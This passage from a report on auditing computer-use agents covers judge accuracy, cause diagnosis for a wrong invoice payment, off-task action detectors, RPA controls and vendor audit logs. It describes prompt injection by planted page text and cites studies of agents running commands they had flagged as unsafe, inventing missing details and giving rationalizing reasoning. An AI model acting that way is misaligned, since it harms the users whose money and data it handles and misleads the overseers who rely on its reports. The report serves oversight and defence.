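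*trajectory-judge* (2026) compares judges that see only the outcome with judges that examine each step, in tests on agents that call software tools. The outcome judge flagged 34% of runs in which the agent had used the wrong tool and 33% of runs with no fault, so it did no better than guessing. A step-by-step judge using a 14-billion-parameter model caught every wrong tool and raised no false alarms. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same method flagged every wrong-tool run but also every faultless run, so it could not tell them apart.

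### How many accepted runs would be wrong

A judge's error rates don't directly show how far to trust the runs it accepts, because that also depends on how often the agent fails. Let *f* be the share of runs that fail, *a* the share of good runs the judge accepts and *b* the share of failed runs it accepts. The share of accepted runs that are wrong is then

*fb* ÷ (*fb* + (1 − *f*)*a*)

Suppose that an agent fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and that the judges make errors at the rates they did on AgentHorizon's hard set:

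| Judge | Runs accepted | Failures among them | Runs rejected | Good runs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, search | 656 | 10 (1.5%) | 344 | 254 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, search | 715 | 25 (3.4%) | 285 | 210 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, all at once | 883 | 39 (4.4%) | 117 | 56 |

GPT-5.5 leaves the fewest failures among the accepted runs, but reviewers would have to check 344 rejected runs, about three quarters of which would be successful. If the agent failed in only 2% of runs, they would have to check 294 rejected runs to find 18 failures. People who check that many good payments may start approving the rejected ones without much thought.

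When an agent fails more often, a larger share of the accepted runs are failures. If half of all runs failed, 12% of the runs GPT-5.5 accepted would be failures, as would 24% of those Claude Opus 4.7 accepted.

A company could require both judges to accept a run. If their errors were independent, they would accept only 2.5% of failed runs, but they would also reject 45% of good ones. Their errors probably aren't independent, because both judges read the same record and may overlook the same detail. They would therefore likely accept between 2.5% of failed runs and the 10% that GPT-5.5 accepts alone.

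GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both date from April 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so current judges probably do better than these figures. A company that wants to use the formula should measure its own judge on its own tasks.

One judge did much better on less adversarial runs. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), three people re-scored 960 runs across 16 applications without seeing the judge's scores. They confirmed 475 of the 480 accepted runs as full successes and considered the other five partial successes. Among the 480 rejected runs, 25 were full successes. The CUA-Universe runs came from agents and included ordinary failures, while AgentHorizon's are all near misses, so the results don't conflict. A judge can therefore be reliable for selecting training data without having been tested on the near misses that most worry an auditor.

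### Combining the evidence

The judge that Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built in *VeriCUA* can go beyond screenshots and inspect files, databases and the live screen after a run. It first explores the application, then lists the requirements and chooses how to check each one. Neither the agent's own claim of success nor a screenshot from before the action can prove that a requirement has been met, though the claim can suggest where to look. To mark a requirement as unmet, the judge needs evidence from at least two separate checks.

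On OSWorld, VeriCUA accepted 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a simpler judge that read the run once and 25.9% for a script that a model wrote for each task. All three used the same Gemini model. Part of the improvement arises because VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22% of runs, which Sun and colleagues counted as rejections. When it did give a verdict, it agreed with OSWorld's own scripts 88.7% of the time, though those scripts sometimes make mistakes.

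These abstentions work like Nian and colleagues' "undecidable from the record" verdict, and they show a company which runs a person needs to examine.

For tasks that change data, *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a check that would catch the extra payment. Software compares the database row by row before and after the run, and a model decides whether the differences match the intended change "and nothing else". The comparison would list the approvals of both 4471 and 4417, so the model wouldn't have to notice from a screenshot that a row had disappeared. The method is designed for artificial environments that start from a known database, so using it on a live ledger would be much easier if the agent had its own login.

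Benchmark designers are also combining methods. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), models decide 11.53% of the benchmark's score, and the benchmark has eight additional safety checks. Its runs average more than 250 steps, about twice the median length in AgentHorizon, so a judge that reads the whole trajectory must search even more steps.

For the invoice agent, a script could check the ledger and a judge could read the trajectory. A person would examine any run where the two disagree or the judge can't decide.

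The company can test both parts with records it already has. It can attach the instruction to pay 4471 to a recording of a payment to 4417 and see whether the judge detects the mismatch. It can also change the approved amount in a copy of the ledger and see whether the script's check fails. Running the judge several times on the same record would show how much its verdict varies.

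## Deciding why a wrong action happened

When an auditor finds that the agent approved invoice 4417 instead of 4471, the remedy depends on the cause. If the clerk's instruction fitted both invoices, the company can reword it. If somebody planted text on the page to redirect the payment, the company must deal with an attacker, and better wording won't help. A failing verdict or a low process score doesn't show which of these happened.

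### Seven ways to the same click

Any cause in this table could leave the same click and the same $9,860 approval in the log.

| Cause | How it leads to 4417 | Evidence that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | The clerk asks for "the supplier's invoice", and the supplier has two | More than one invoice fits the instruction |
| Faulty plan or memory | The agent mixes up the number partway through | The stated target differs from the instruction, and nothing on the screen prompted the change |
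| Misread screen | The agent takes "4417" for "4471" | The agent's description of the screen contradicts the image it received |
| Poor grounding | The agent finds 4471, but its coordinates are one row off | The description fits the image, but the click point is on another row of that image |
| Stale screen | A new row moves the list before the click lands | The click point is on 4471 in the image received and on 4417 in the frame at dispatch |
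| Planted instruction (prompt injection) | A note on the page tells the agent to pay 4417 | The model received text asking for the payment, and doesn't make it when the text is absent |
| A goal the user didn't set | The agent decides to clear other unpaid bills too | The agent reads and aims correctly, nobody planted an instruction, and other steps serve the same goal |

An auditor can narrow the list of possible causes by checking whether four things refer to the same invoice: the instruction, the agent's stated target, whatever is under the click point in the image the model received, and the element the click hit.

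- If the stated target doesn't match the instruction, the likely causes are a faulty plan, a planted instruction or a goal of the agent's own.
- If the stated target doesn't match what is under the click point in the image, the agent misread the screen or aimed badly.
- If the image doesn't match the element hit, the screen changed before the click landed.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, diagnosed 204 failed OSWorld runs in much this way. Their annotators started from the visible failure and worked back to the earliest step that introduced a new mistake. In one run, the agent was asked to make a line chart but produced one with points and no lines. The mistake was at step 21, where the agent wrote that "Points and Lines" was already selected although the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted.

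Of the failures, 110 were attributed to planning and control errors, such as skipping a step or stopping too early, 36 to misperceiving the screen, 25 to poor grounding or clumsy interaction, and 13 to the software or the benchmark. The remaining 20 tasks were impossible by design, and the agent failed to notice. No failures were attributed to a badly timed screen change or a planted distraction, so the counts don't show how common those causes are.

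Two annotators independently chose the same category for 94.6% of runs and the same step for 85.8%. They could both see a model's proposed diagnosis, which may have raised their agreement. Models working alone did much worse. On 144 runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model named the right category 61.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for always answering "planning and control". No model identified both the exact kind of error and the step in more than 19.4% of those runs. Newer models probably do better, but an auditor still has to check an automated diagnosis.

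### The wrong invoice, one layer at a time

The minimum record is enough to diagnose the stale-screen version of the invoice error, because the image the model received shows invoice 4471 at the point where the agent clicked. An agent that had misread the list, aimed badly or meant to pay 4417 would have clicked somewhere else in that image.

Suppose the list never moved and the agent still approved 4417. Each layer of evidence would then rule out some of the possible causes.

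| Evidence added | What it shows | Ruled out | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click log and ledger | Click at (612, 418); 4417 approved | Nothing | All seven |
| Instruction | "Pay invoice 4471, for $1,240" | Ambiguous instruction | The other six |
| Image received, frame at dispatch, element hit | 4417 under the pointer throughout | Stale screen | Faulty plan, misreading, poor grounding, planted instruction, own goal |
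| Everything else the model received | No text about paying 4417 or its supplier | Planted instruction | Faulty plan, misreading, poor grounding, own goal |
| Agent's description of the screen | "4471 is in the second row", where the image has 4417 | Faulty plan and poor grounding, if the description is honest | Misreading, own goal |
| Reruns with the suppliers' names swapped | The agent still sometimes picks 4417 | A goal of paying that supplier | Misreading, and goals the test didn't cover |

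The search for planted text has to include earlier screenshots and any listing of the page's structure that the model received, because the listing can contain text that isn't visible on the screen.

If the agent wrote nothing about the screen, the auditor can't separate misreading from poor grounding. Poor grounding was more common in Zhang and colleagues' runs, where 21 failed because the agent picked the wrong target and eight because it misread something visible, but those counts are a poor guide here because 4417 and 4471 are unusually easy to confuse. The auditor would do better to give the saved image to the same version of the model many times, asking it in some runs to read out the invoice numbers and in others to click a named row.

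The auditor can tell a misreading from a preference by swapping the suppliers' names. An agent that misreads the number will still pick 4417 now and then, whichever supplier is listed there. An agent that favours the supplier will now pay 4471, because that row has the supplier's name. If the agent makes the mistake in only 2% of runs, the auditor needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

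Even then, the test can't rule out a goal that depends on something the auditor didn't vary. The labelling rules in *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026), a study of phone agents, allow for this kind of doubt. The labeller scores each possible cause from 0 (absent) to 3 (dominant), cites a step or screenshot, and answers "unknown" if the evidence is too thin. Auditors could use the same rules in their reports.

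### Detecting actions that depart from the task

Some of these causes leave signs before the click. *When Actions Go Off-Task*, from February 2026, describes a detector that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's task. An action passes if it follows the user's instruction and nobody else's, causes no unauthorized or unwanted result, and plausibly contributes to the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still pass.

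Wrong actions fall into three classes: following malicious instructions, causing harm unintentionally, and doing something harmless but irrelevant. MisActBench, a benchmark for testing detectors, contains 2,264 labelled actions from 558 trajectories. Of these actions, 1,000 are off-task, including 562 that follow malicious instructions, which come from running agents on existing attack benchmarks. Unintended harm is rare in normal runs, so the benchmark also includes examples spliced into good trajectories. In one, the agent extracts the subtitles from a video as asked, then deletes the video as if tidying up.

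The DeAction detector receives the instruction, the current screenshot, the proposed action and a short summary of each earlier step. A quick check approves obviously suitable actions. For the rest, a model looks for planted instructions, works out what the action does, predicts the result and compares it with the task. In a test on a quarter of the data, DeAction did worst when its history contained only past actions. Adding the old screenshots helped, and using summaries instead helped more and cut the time per step from 18 seconds to 11.

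The researchers compared DeAction with two earlier methods, adapted to screens. Task Shield breaks the task and the action into small instructions and compares them. InferAct guesses the task from the agent's behaviour and compares the guess with the real instruction. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the model for all three, the results were:

| Detector | Off-task actions caught | Flagged actions that were really off-task |
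|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| Task Shield | 73.6% | 61.3% |
| InferAct | 70.1% | 56.0% |

DeAction's main advantage is far fewer false alarms. It caught 90% of actions that followed malicious instructions, 74% of those that caused unintended harm and 68% of the irrelevant ones. It was much less reliable at identifying which type of wrong action it had caught. Of the off-task actions it classed as unintended harm, only 41% were in that category.

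Even with a correct class, an auditor would still have to do most of the work of finding the cause. Approving the wrong invoice is classed as unintended harm whether the agent misread the number, aimed badly or acted on a stale screen. DeAction also can't detect a change that happens after its check. In live tests, its checks took an average of 7.2 seconds per step, slightly longer than the gap Xu measured between looking and clicking, which gives the screen more time to change.

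The live tests also show that a flag is weak evidence of an attack. DeAction flagged 17.8% of steps in 50 tasks with planted instructions, but also 15.9% of steps in tasks with no attacker. Some of its false alarms came from misidentifying what the agent clicked, which is also a problem for auditors reading raw logs. In one, it matched a click at (339, 76) to the wrong menu and concluded that the agent had gone off task. Even so, in the tasks with planted instructions, DeAction cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 42% to 4% and 32% to 2% for two other agents.

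### The user's own goal, pursued too far

An agent can also do damage while pursuing the goal it was given. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) calls this blind goal-directedness and tests for it with the BLIND-ACT benchmark. Its 90 tasks are split equally among requests that sound harmless but become harmful in context, ambiguous requests, and contradictory or impossible requests. One contradictory request is to protect confidential files by letting every user read and change them.

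The nine models tested showed the behaviour in 80.8% of tasks on average and carried the unwanted action through in 41.3%. The researchers wrote and refined the tasks to bring out this behaviour, so it is probably much rarer in ordinary work. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are also no longer current.

In the ambiguous tasks, two causes can combine to produce a wrong action. In one task, the user asks the agent to run "a script" that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two. Agents often chose by name without reading either script, and the one they ran deleted all the files. The user's wording made the mistake possible, but an agent that opened the scripts or asked the user would have avoided it. In other tasks, agents invented missing details such as email addresses and transfer amounts. An auditor who finds an ambiguous instruction should also check whether the agent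 had an easy way to resolve it.

A judge model scored the runs by reading the agent's reasoning, its actions and the accessibility tree at each step. It agreed with the majority of three people on 93.75% of verdicts for 48 runs, all by the same agent. But the judge also had notes for each task on what to look for, which an auditor investigating an unexpected payment wouldn't have.

### Whether stated reasoning shows intention

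Much of this diagnosis relies on what the agent wrote before it acted. In the chart error, for example, the agent's text showed that it had misread the dialog box. The case for using such text is strongest when auditors want to know what the agent had decided to do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that agents almost always carry out the decision they state. Some measurements had suggested otherwise because the software used to extract decisions from the text often picked an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected.

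An agent's written reasoning can also be good evidence when the agent needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which a model's written reasoning tended to reflect how it reached its answer in such cases. An agent may need written steps to work out which of 40 invoices are overdue, but it probably doesn't need them to click a button labelled "Approve", so its explanation of the click may deserve less trust.

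The case against trusting an agent's written reasoning is strongest when the question is why the agent chose its target. Researchers have tested this by putting a hint in a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint admits it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but that in one such study they mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. A planted note could likewise influence an agent that never mentions it. If the agent writes "the note asks me to pay 4417, so I will", an auditor has strong evidence of prompt injection, but silence about the note is weak evidence that it had no effect.

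A model's plausible explanation for an action is weak evidence of why it took that action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that written reasoning can contain everything needed to justify an answer even when the model answers directly from the prompt, which makes the reasoning a rationalization.

An agent's click can also differ from its stated decision. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* tested phone agents and found that even those with 72 billion parameters reasoned to the right action but performed a wrong one in more than 10% of steps. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that agents do what they say. The example in the paper reporting that finding is a choice between calling and raising in poker, which involves no coordinates, whereas a phone agent can choose the right button and miss it. Some of the mismatches in the phone study may also be measurement errors,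 because software inferred the intended action from the agent's reasoning.

Shayegani and colleagues describe two wrong actions that poor aim can't explain. In one run, o4-mini wrote that a command giving every user access to files was insecure, recommended a safer one, and then typed the insecure command. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition wouldn't fit on a 54 GB disk, then went ahead because the user had asked for it. The reasoning in both runs shows that the model had recognized the problem, but an auditor who saw only the logged command might have concluded that it hadn't.

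*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful step: the agent's response is based on what the interface shows, and its action matches its stated intent. An auditor can check both using the image the agent received and the element it clicked. Neither check shows whether the stated reason was the real one. To test that, *Position* (2026) describes changing whatever the model called decisive and observing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If the agent wrote that it approved an invoice because payment was due that day, the auditor could move the due date in a test copy. If the agent still approves the invoice just as often, it probably had another reason.

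The agent's text can also bias whoever reads it. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, warn that models that review clicks in advance may approve a click at the wrong coordinates because the agent's intention is sensible. They trained their own reviewer with the agent's intention hidden in 30% of examples and a marker drawn at the click point. Gemini 3 Flash completed 41.4% of tasks without a reviewer, 50.4% with the new one and 36.1% with one earlier reviewer. The new reviewer also kept a better history, so hiding the text may account for only part of the gain. An auditor can easily take a similar precaution by identifying what is under the click before reading the agent's explanation.

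### Fault in the agent, the operator or the interface

Finding the cause doesn't settle who was at fault. If a stale screen led to the $9,860 payment, the accounting program moved a button under the pointer, and its confirmation box may not have named the invoice. The operator may have run the agent without a check before each click, or let it approve payments over $1,000 without a manager's approval. If the box did name invoice 4417, the agent pressed Enter without reading it.

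One run is often not enough to tell these causes apart. In *DiagEval*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that test newly written software, where a failed test may mean that the software is broken or that the agent used it badly. If a button looks the same after a click, the button may be broken, the click may have missed, or the result may be out of view. Their system investigates by trying another route to the same result, scrolling or opening menus to reveal more of the screen, or repeating the action to see whether it fails again. It corrected 45.6% to 62.1% of cases where an agent had wrongly blamed the software, compared with 17.5% to 46.2% for methods that mostly retried. An auditor could use the same checks on a test copy of the accounting program.

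The interface's contribution is easier to measure when everything else stays the same. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, gave seven agents the same tasks on clean screens and on screens with everyday nuisances such as pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. The benchmark has 207 tasks and 42 kinds of nuisance, and a run counts as safe if the agent avoids the unsafe actions and results listed for its task. Safety fell for all seven agents:

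| Agent | Safe runs, clean screens | Safe runs, noisy screens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | 98.6% | 78.6% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | 100% | 80.0% |
| AppAgent | 100% | 54.3% |

These are the three largest falls, and the smallest was about 3%. The two phone agents did only 35 of the tasks, so their figures are less certain. The judge, GPT-5.5, matched human judgments of safety in 97.2% of a sample.

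The instructions and agents were the same in both conditions, so the noisy screens caused the drop. But people who tried a sample of the noisy tasks completed all of them within the agents' ten-step limit, so the agents contributed too. Since the question of blame has no single answer, it is more useful to ask which party could have prevented the error most easily.

Wu and colleagues also found that noise changed the agents' routes even when the agents succeeded. On average, turning a successful clean run into its noisy counterpart took edits equal to 81% of the clean run's length. A strange detour is therefore poor evidence that an agent was pursuing a goal of its own.

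The fault can also lie with the person who gave the instruction. *OS-Harm*, a benchmark of 150 tasks, separates deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection by an attacker, and misbehaviour by the model itself. The models it tested complied with many of the misuse requests, were fairly vulnerable to injection, and occasionally did something unsafe unprompted. Measured against human labels, its automated judge had an F1 score of 0.76 for whether the agent completed the task and 0.79 for whether it acted safely. F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The judge is therefore accurate enough to sort a large set of runs, but not to decide who is to blame for a single wrong action.

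An agent that pays a fraudulent invoice sends the same clicks whether it is following a request from the clerk using it or a note on the page. To tell whether the clerk was dishonest or the agent was deceived, the auditor needs to know where each instruction came from. The harness should therefore label the user's messages separately from text the agent read on the screen.

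## Lessons from auditing office automation robots

To decide who could most easily have prevented a wrong payment, an auditor has to look at the controls the company had in place. Companies already have controls for robotic process automation (RPA), in which scripted programs called bots do routine office work through the same windows and buttons that people use. Most methods for auditing bots also suit computer-use agents, but an auditor of bots relies heavily on reading the script, and an agent doesn't have one.

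### How a company controls a bot

In *Organizational RPA Adoption and Internal Auditing*, written for the IT auditors' association ISACA, Raval and Smith (2020) want internal auditors involved from the start, because automating a process can remove controls that were part of it. For example, a clerk who copied invoices from email into a company's accounting program might have noticed an unfamiliar supplier. If a bot takes over that work, the auditor should ask what will catch an unfamiliar supplier now. Raval and Smith also ask auditors to check that automated controls work as designed.

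A developer then writes the script. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide for US government agencies, calls for a design document that lists the bot's steps, its controls and the systems it affects. An auditor can compare this document with the code. Different people should develop, test and run the bot, and the employee who used to do the task should confirm the results. An administrator with no access to the development environment then moves the bot to the live system, so the developer can't change it after testing.

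Later changes to a bot need a formal request, a test and an approval. *How do you audit a robot?* (2018), guidance from the British accountancy body ICAEW, advises internal auditors to look for a log of changes, copies of earlier versions and limits on who can make a change. The Federal RPA Community of Practice also wants each bot to have a unique name and bots that run unattended to have their own credentials. The accounting program can then record a bot's entries separately from any employee's.

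*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) lists 14 requirements for bots. It was written for COSO, a committee of American accounting bodies that publishes a well-known framework for internal controls. Its checklists cover whether the company has an up-to-date inventory of its bots, separates development from deployment, and gets an alert when a bot departs from its schedule. An auditor should also be able to retrace and reproduce anything a bot did unattended.

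When a bot meets a case its script can't handle, it should put the case in an exception queue for a person. Raval and Smith describe a bot that checks signatures on cheques. In early tests it verified 80% of the signatures and passed the rest to people. ICAEW asks auditors to check that somebody deals with such cases promptly, and to test the kill-switch that stops a bot when something goes wrong.

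The last control is reconciliation, which means comparing what the bot should have done with the entries in the system of record. Under the federal guide, each bot's operating plan states the expected output or batch size, which an auditor can compare with the ledger.

All this guidance rests on professional experience. None of it includes measurements of how many errors the controls prevent.

### What a bot's log contains

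A bot's log can contain very little about what the bot did. ServiceNow's *View automation logs in RPA Hub* gives six sample messages from a bot that processes invoices, including "Update to accounting system in progress" and "Invoice processed successfully". None includes an invoice number or amount. The developer decides what each message contains and where in the script to put it. The software adds the time, a sequence number, a severity level and the name of the job.

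The bot writes "Invoice processed successfully" when it reaches that line of its script. If the developer put the line before the step that waits for the server's reply, the message appears even when the server rejects the invoice.

The log is also short. ServiceNow keeps the latest 8,000 records and deletes older ones every five minutes. If a bot wrote all six messages for every invoice, the log would cover about

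8,000 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,333 invoices

The federal guide mentions bots that process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch. After a batch of 10,000 invoices, only about the last 13% would still be in the log, so the company would need to copy the records elsewhere while the bot was running.

RPA platforms also keep a log of how people manage the bots. Older documentation from Automation Anywhere, another RPA vendor, describes a log that covers more than 60 kinds of action, such as deploying a bot, choosing which version is ready for live use and changing a credential. Each entry, including those for failed attempts, records who acted, when, on which device and with what result. Access to the log is view-only and depends on a person's role.

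With these two logs and the script, an auditor who reads "Invoice processed successfully" can find out which version of the bot was in use, open that version and read the steps that come before the message.

### Reviewing the script or reviewing the click

A bot's click gets its meaning from a script that somebody reviewed beforehand. The script might tell the bot to find the row with the invoice number from the email and press Approve in that row. A computer-use agent chooses each click at run time, after looking at the screen. The closest thing it has to a script is its instruction, "pay invoice 4471", which doesn't specify any clicks.

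The RPA guidance relies on bots following a fixed script. ICAEW writes that a robot "never deviates" from its programming. The federal guide describes bots as less risky than people from a strict compliance standpoint, because they "can only do what they are programmed to do". A bot does make only the inputs it was programmed to make, but those inputs can have unintended effects. If the script locates a button by its position and a new row moves the list, the bot will approve the wrong invoice, just as an agent would. But an auditor can find that weakness by reading the script before the bot makes any payments.

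A script is also easier to test. If it has five yes-or-no decisions and no loops, it has at most 2⁵ = 32 routes, and a tester can try them all. Nobody can list an agent's routes in this way, so testing can only estimate how often it goes wrong. If *n* independent test payments produce no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about

3/*n*

An agent would have to make about 3,000 payments without a mistake to show that its error rate is below one in 1,000. ICAEW recommends parallel running, in which the automated and manual processes both do the work and somebody compares the results. At 40 payments a day, a parallel run of 3,000 payments would take 75 working days. An agent that passed could still make up to ten mistakes in every 10,000 payments.

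### Which controls work for an agent

| Control | Does it transfer? | What to check for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approved script | No | Approved tasks, programs and spending limits |
| Change control | With changes | Versions of the model, standing instructions, harness and settings |
| Separate identity and credentials | Yes | The agent has its own login in every program it uses |
| Separation of duties | With changes | The agent's permissions, as well as who builds and runs it |
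| Inventory | With changes | Every account and computer an agent can use |
| Schedule monitoring | With changes | Limits on the number and value of payments |
| Developer's log messages | No | Records of what each click hit and what changed |
| Exception queue | With changes | Rules outside the agent that send cases to a person |
| Kill-switch | Yes | It works in the middle of a task |
| Reproducing a run | Mostly no | A record complete enough to retrace the run |
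| Reconciliation | Yes | Requests against the system of record |

Change control needs the most adjustment. Reviewers can compare two versions of an RPA script line by line, but they can't compare two versions of a model this way, so the company has to repeat its tests after a model update. If it had relied on 3,000 payments made without error, the update puts that evidence in doubt. The company should therefore pin the agent to a specific model version where the provider allows this, and record the version with every run.

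Separation of duties can break down with both RPA and agents. The federal guide warns that RPA is so simple that one person could develop, test and run a bot within days. With an agent, a clerk can do the equivalent in a minute by typing an instruction, and nobody else tests it. Requiring a second person to approve every instruction would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, but a company could require approval for standing instructions that the agent uses every day.

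The agent can also combine duties that the company divides among its staff. An agent with broad permissions could add a supplier, enter that supplier's invoice and approve it. A reviewer would notice this sequence in a bot's script. For an agent, the accounting program has to prevent it by blocking the agent's login from approving any invoice entered under that login.

Agents change the exception queue because they handle surprises differently from bots. A well-designed bot stops if it has no rule for the warning about changed bank details, and a person looks at the invoice. An agent can usually find a way to continue, which is a large part of its appeal, but it might do so by clicking "Don't show this again". The company can't rely on the agent to recognize every case that needs a person, so it needs rules that apply regardless of the agent's output, such as holding any payment to a supplier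 whose bank details changed in the past month.

The federal guide recommends human approval at set points in a bot's work for certain categories of transaction. This also works well for computer-use agents, provided the approval screen gets the invoice number and amount from the accounting program. If it shows the agent's description instead, a manager could approve "invoice 4471" while the agent has 4417 open.

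Reproducing a run is harder, because an agent given the same instruction and screen may act differently. With a good record, the auditor can still retrace what happened, which is half of what Eulerich and colleagues require.

The federal guide also warns that employees gradually forget how to do a task once a bot takes it over. This may matter more with agents, since reviewers need that knowledge to recognize a payment that looks normal but isn't. Processing a few invoices by hand each week would help clerks retain it.

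### Reconciling a day of payments

Suppose clerks ask the agent to make six payments in one day, and the agent has to type in the amounts. It has its own login, so the auditor can export all the payments the ledger records under that login and compare them with the requests.

| Invoice | Requested | In the ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4390 | $75 | $75 | Match |
| 4417 | None | $9,860 | Nobody requested it |
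| 4471 | $1,240 | None | Missing |
| 4480 | $560 | $650 | Wrong amount |
| 4493 | $2,150 | $2,150 | Match |
| 4502 | $310 | $310 and $310 | Paid twice |
| 4510 | $890 | $890 | Match |
| Total | $5,225 | $14,245 | $9,020 too much |

The four errors explain the whole difference:

$9,860 − $1,240 + $90 + $310 = $9,020

The auditor has found all four without opening a screenshot, possibly early enough to stop the payments. The comparison also covers every payment, while a random sample could easily have missed the one for 4417.

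The auditor has to match individual invoices, not just totals. If the agent had paid somebody else's $1,240 invoice instead of invoice 4471, the total would have been the same. Before anyone pays 4471 again, the auditor should also search the rest of the ledger, because a colleague may already have paid it under another login.

The list of requests must come from the people who made them. If the auditor compiles it from the agent's account of its instructions, a planted note asking for payment of 4417 could be listed as a request, and the payment would then match it.

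Some errors never appear in this comparison:

| Error | Why the comparison misses it | Where it might appear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened a payroll page | Viewing data changes nothing in the ledger | The payroll program's access log |
| It emailed a payment notice to the wrong person | The email isn't a payment | The mail server's log |
| It paid 4493 without a manager's approval | The invoice and amount match | The approval system |
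| It paid 4510 into a fraudster's bank account | The invoice and amount match | The bank's payment records |
| It turned off a warning | The setting isn't in the ledger | Screenshots from around the click |
| A clerk requested payment of a fake invoice | The request and the payment match | Order and delivery records |

For several of these, the auditor can run a similar comparison on another record. A script could compare the address on each payment notice with the supplier's address on file, and the bank account with the one on file before any recent change.

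Auditing what an agent viewed is harder than auditing what it changed, because many programs record changes but not every page that somebody opens, so there may be no access log to check. If the agent opens the payroll page by mistake and the harness takes a screenshot, an image of people's salaries goes to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The screenshot trail may then be the only evidence of what the agent disclosed.

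### What administrators can see in commercial agents

A company that buys a computer-use agent usually depends on the vendor for much of the record. The vendors' documentation describes very different records:

| Record | What it includes | What it leaves out by default | Default retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's computer-use log | Actions, coordinates, times, screenshots, credentials used | No listed field for the element hit | 7 days |
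| Anthropic's session transcripts | Prompts, replies, tool calls, text results | Screenshots and reasoning | 6 years for sessions on users' computers |
| Anthropic's telemetry for Cowork | Tool names, success or failure, approvals | Prompts, replies and tool inputs | Up to the customer |
| OpenAI's compliance logs | Events and conversations in a company's ChatGPT workspace | Activity in the Atlas browser | 30 days |

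The log from Microsoft's agent-building product, Copilot Studio, is the most useful for working out what a click did. It includes a screenshot for each step and lists the websites, programs and credentials the agent used. The list of credentials could reveal that an agent used a manager's saved login. Microsoft can also give an agent its own identity and log its sign-ins, as the RPA guidance recommends for bots.

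If the log lasts only seven days, a company that reconciles its accounts monthly would discover many errors after the log had gone. Administrators can extend the period or keep the log forever. They can also store it without screenshots, but the agent's separate transcript still includes them. A company that removes screenshots from the log to protect private data may therefore still be storing them.

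An audit depends on who can open the records as well as how long they are kept. According to a 2026 Microsoft presentation, only an agent's owner can open the screenshots and messages in its history, which is a problem if the owner is the person being audited. Administrators can send the run logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, but they have to turn this on.

Anthropic's transcripts last much longer but contain less visual evidence. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* covers several products, including Claude in Chrome, an extension that works in the user's browser. The transcript replaces each screenshot with the words "image content not shown". An auditor reviewing a click by coordinates would get the coordinates without the image, much like the two-line log of the original invoice task. The transcript includes any text listing of the page that the tool returned, but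 cuts each text entry at 10,000 bytes unless the auditor requests more.

In these transcripts, every message from one call to the model has the same timestamp, so a click may happen several seconds after its recorded time. Auditors should allow for this delay when they match transcripts to the ledger. The transcripts can also contain passwords, which Anthropic doesn't mask, so the company should limit who can retrieve the transcripts.

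On business plans, Anthropic offers Claude's control of the whole desktop only in a newer version of the app that combines chat with Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Administrators retrieve chats from that version through a separate part of the system, so the session-transcript rules may not apply.

Telemetry is a stream of events that a company can send to its own monitoring software. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that each event can show whether a person approved an action or existing permissions allowed it, which helps an auditor check whether human approval really happened. But tool inputs are off by default, so the auditor might learn that a person approved an action without learning what the action was. Anthropic also says that event numbers restart when a paused session resumes, so a repeated number doesn't mean that somebody has altered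 the log.

Anthropic captures transcripts of sessions on employees' computers only while the customer has the compliance system turned on, and nobody can fill the gaps later. Anthropic's training material for administrators therefore recommends turning the system on before employees get access and naming somebody to read the records.

OpenAI tells customers who want to keep logs for more than 30 days to download them continuously. As of July 2026, OpenAI's Atlas browser sent nothing to those logs, and its record of agent activity might not follow a company's retention rules. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists published versions and run details among the data workspace agents can produce, which would help with change control. The list doesn't include clicks or screenshots.

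According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent stops taking screenshots when the user takes control of its browser to log in. This keeps passwords out of the record, but it also hides anything else the user does before handing back control, such as approving an invoice.

Vendors change these products often, so an auditor should test the records as well as read the documentation. For example, the auditor can have the agent pay a small test invoice, wait until the default retention period has passed, and then try to identify the invoice from the remaining records.
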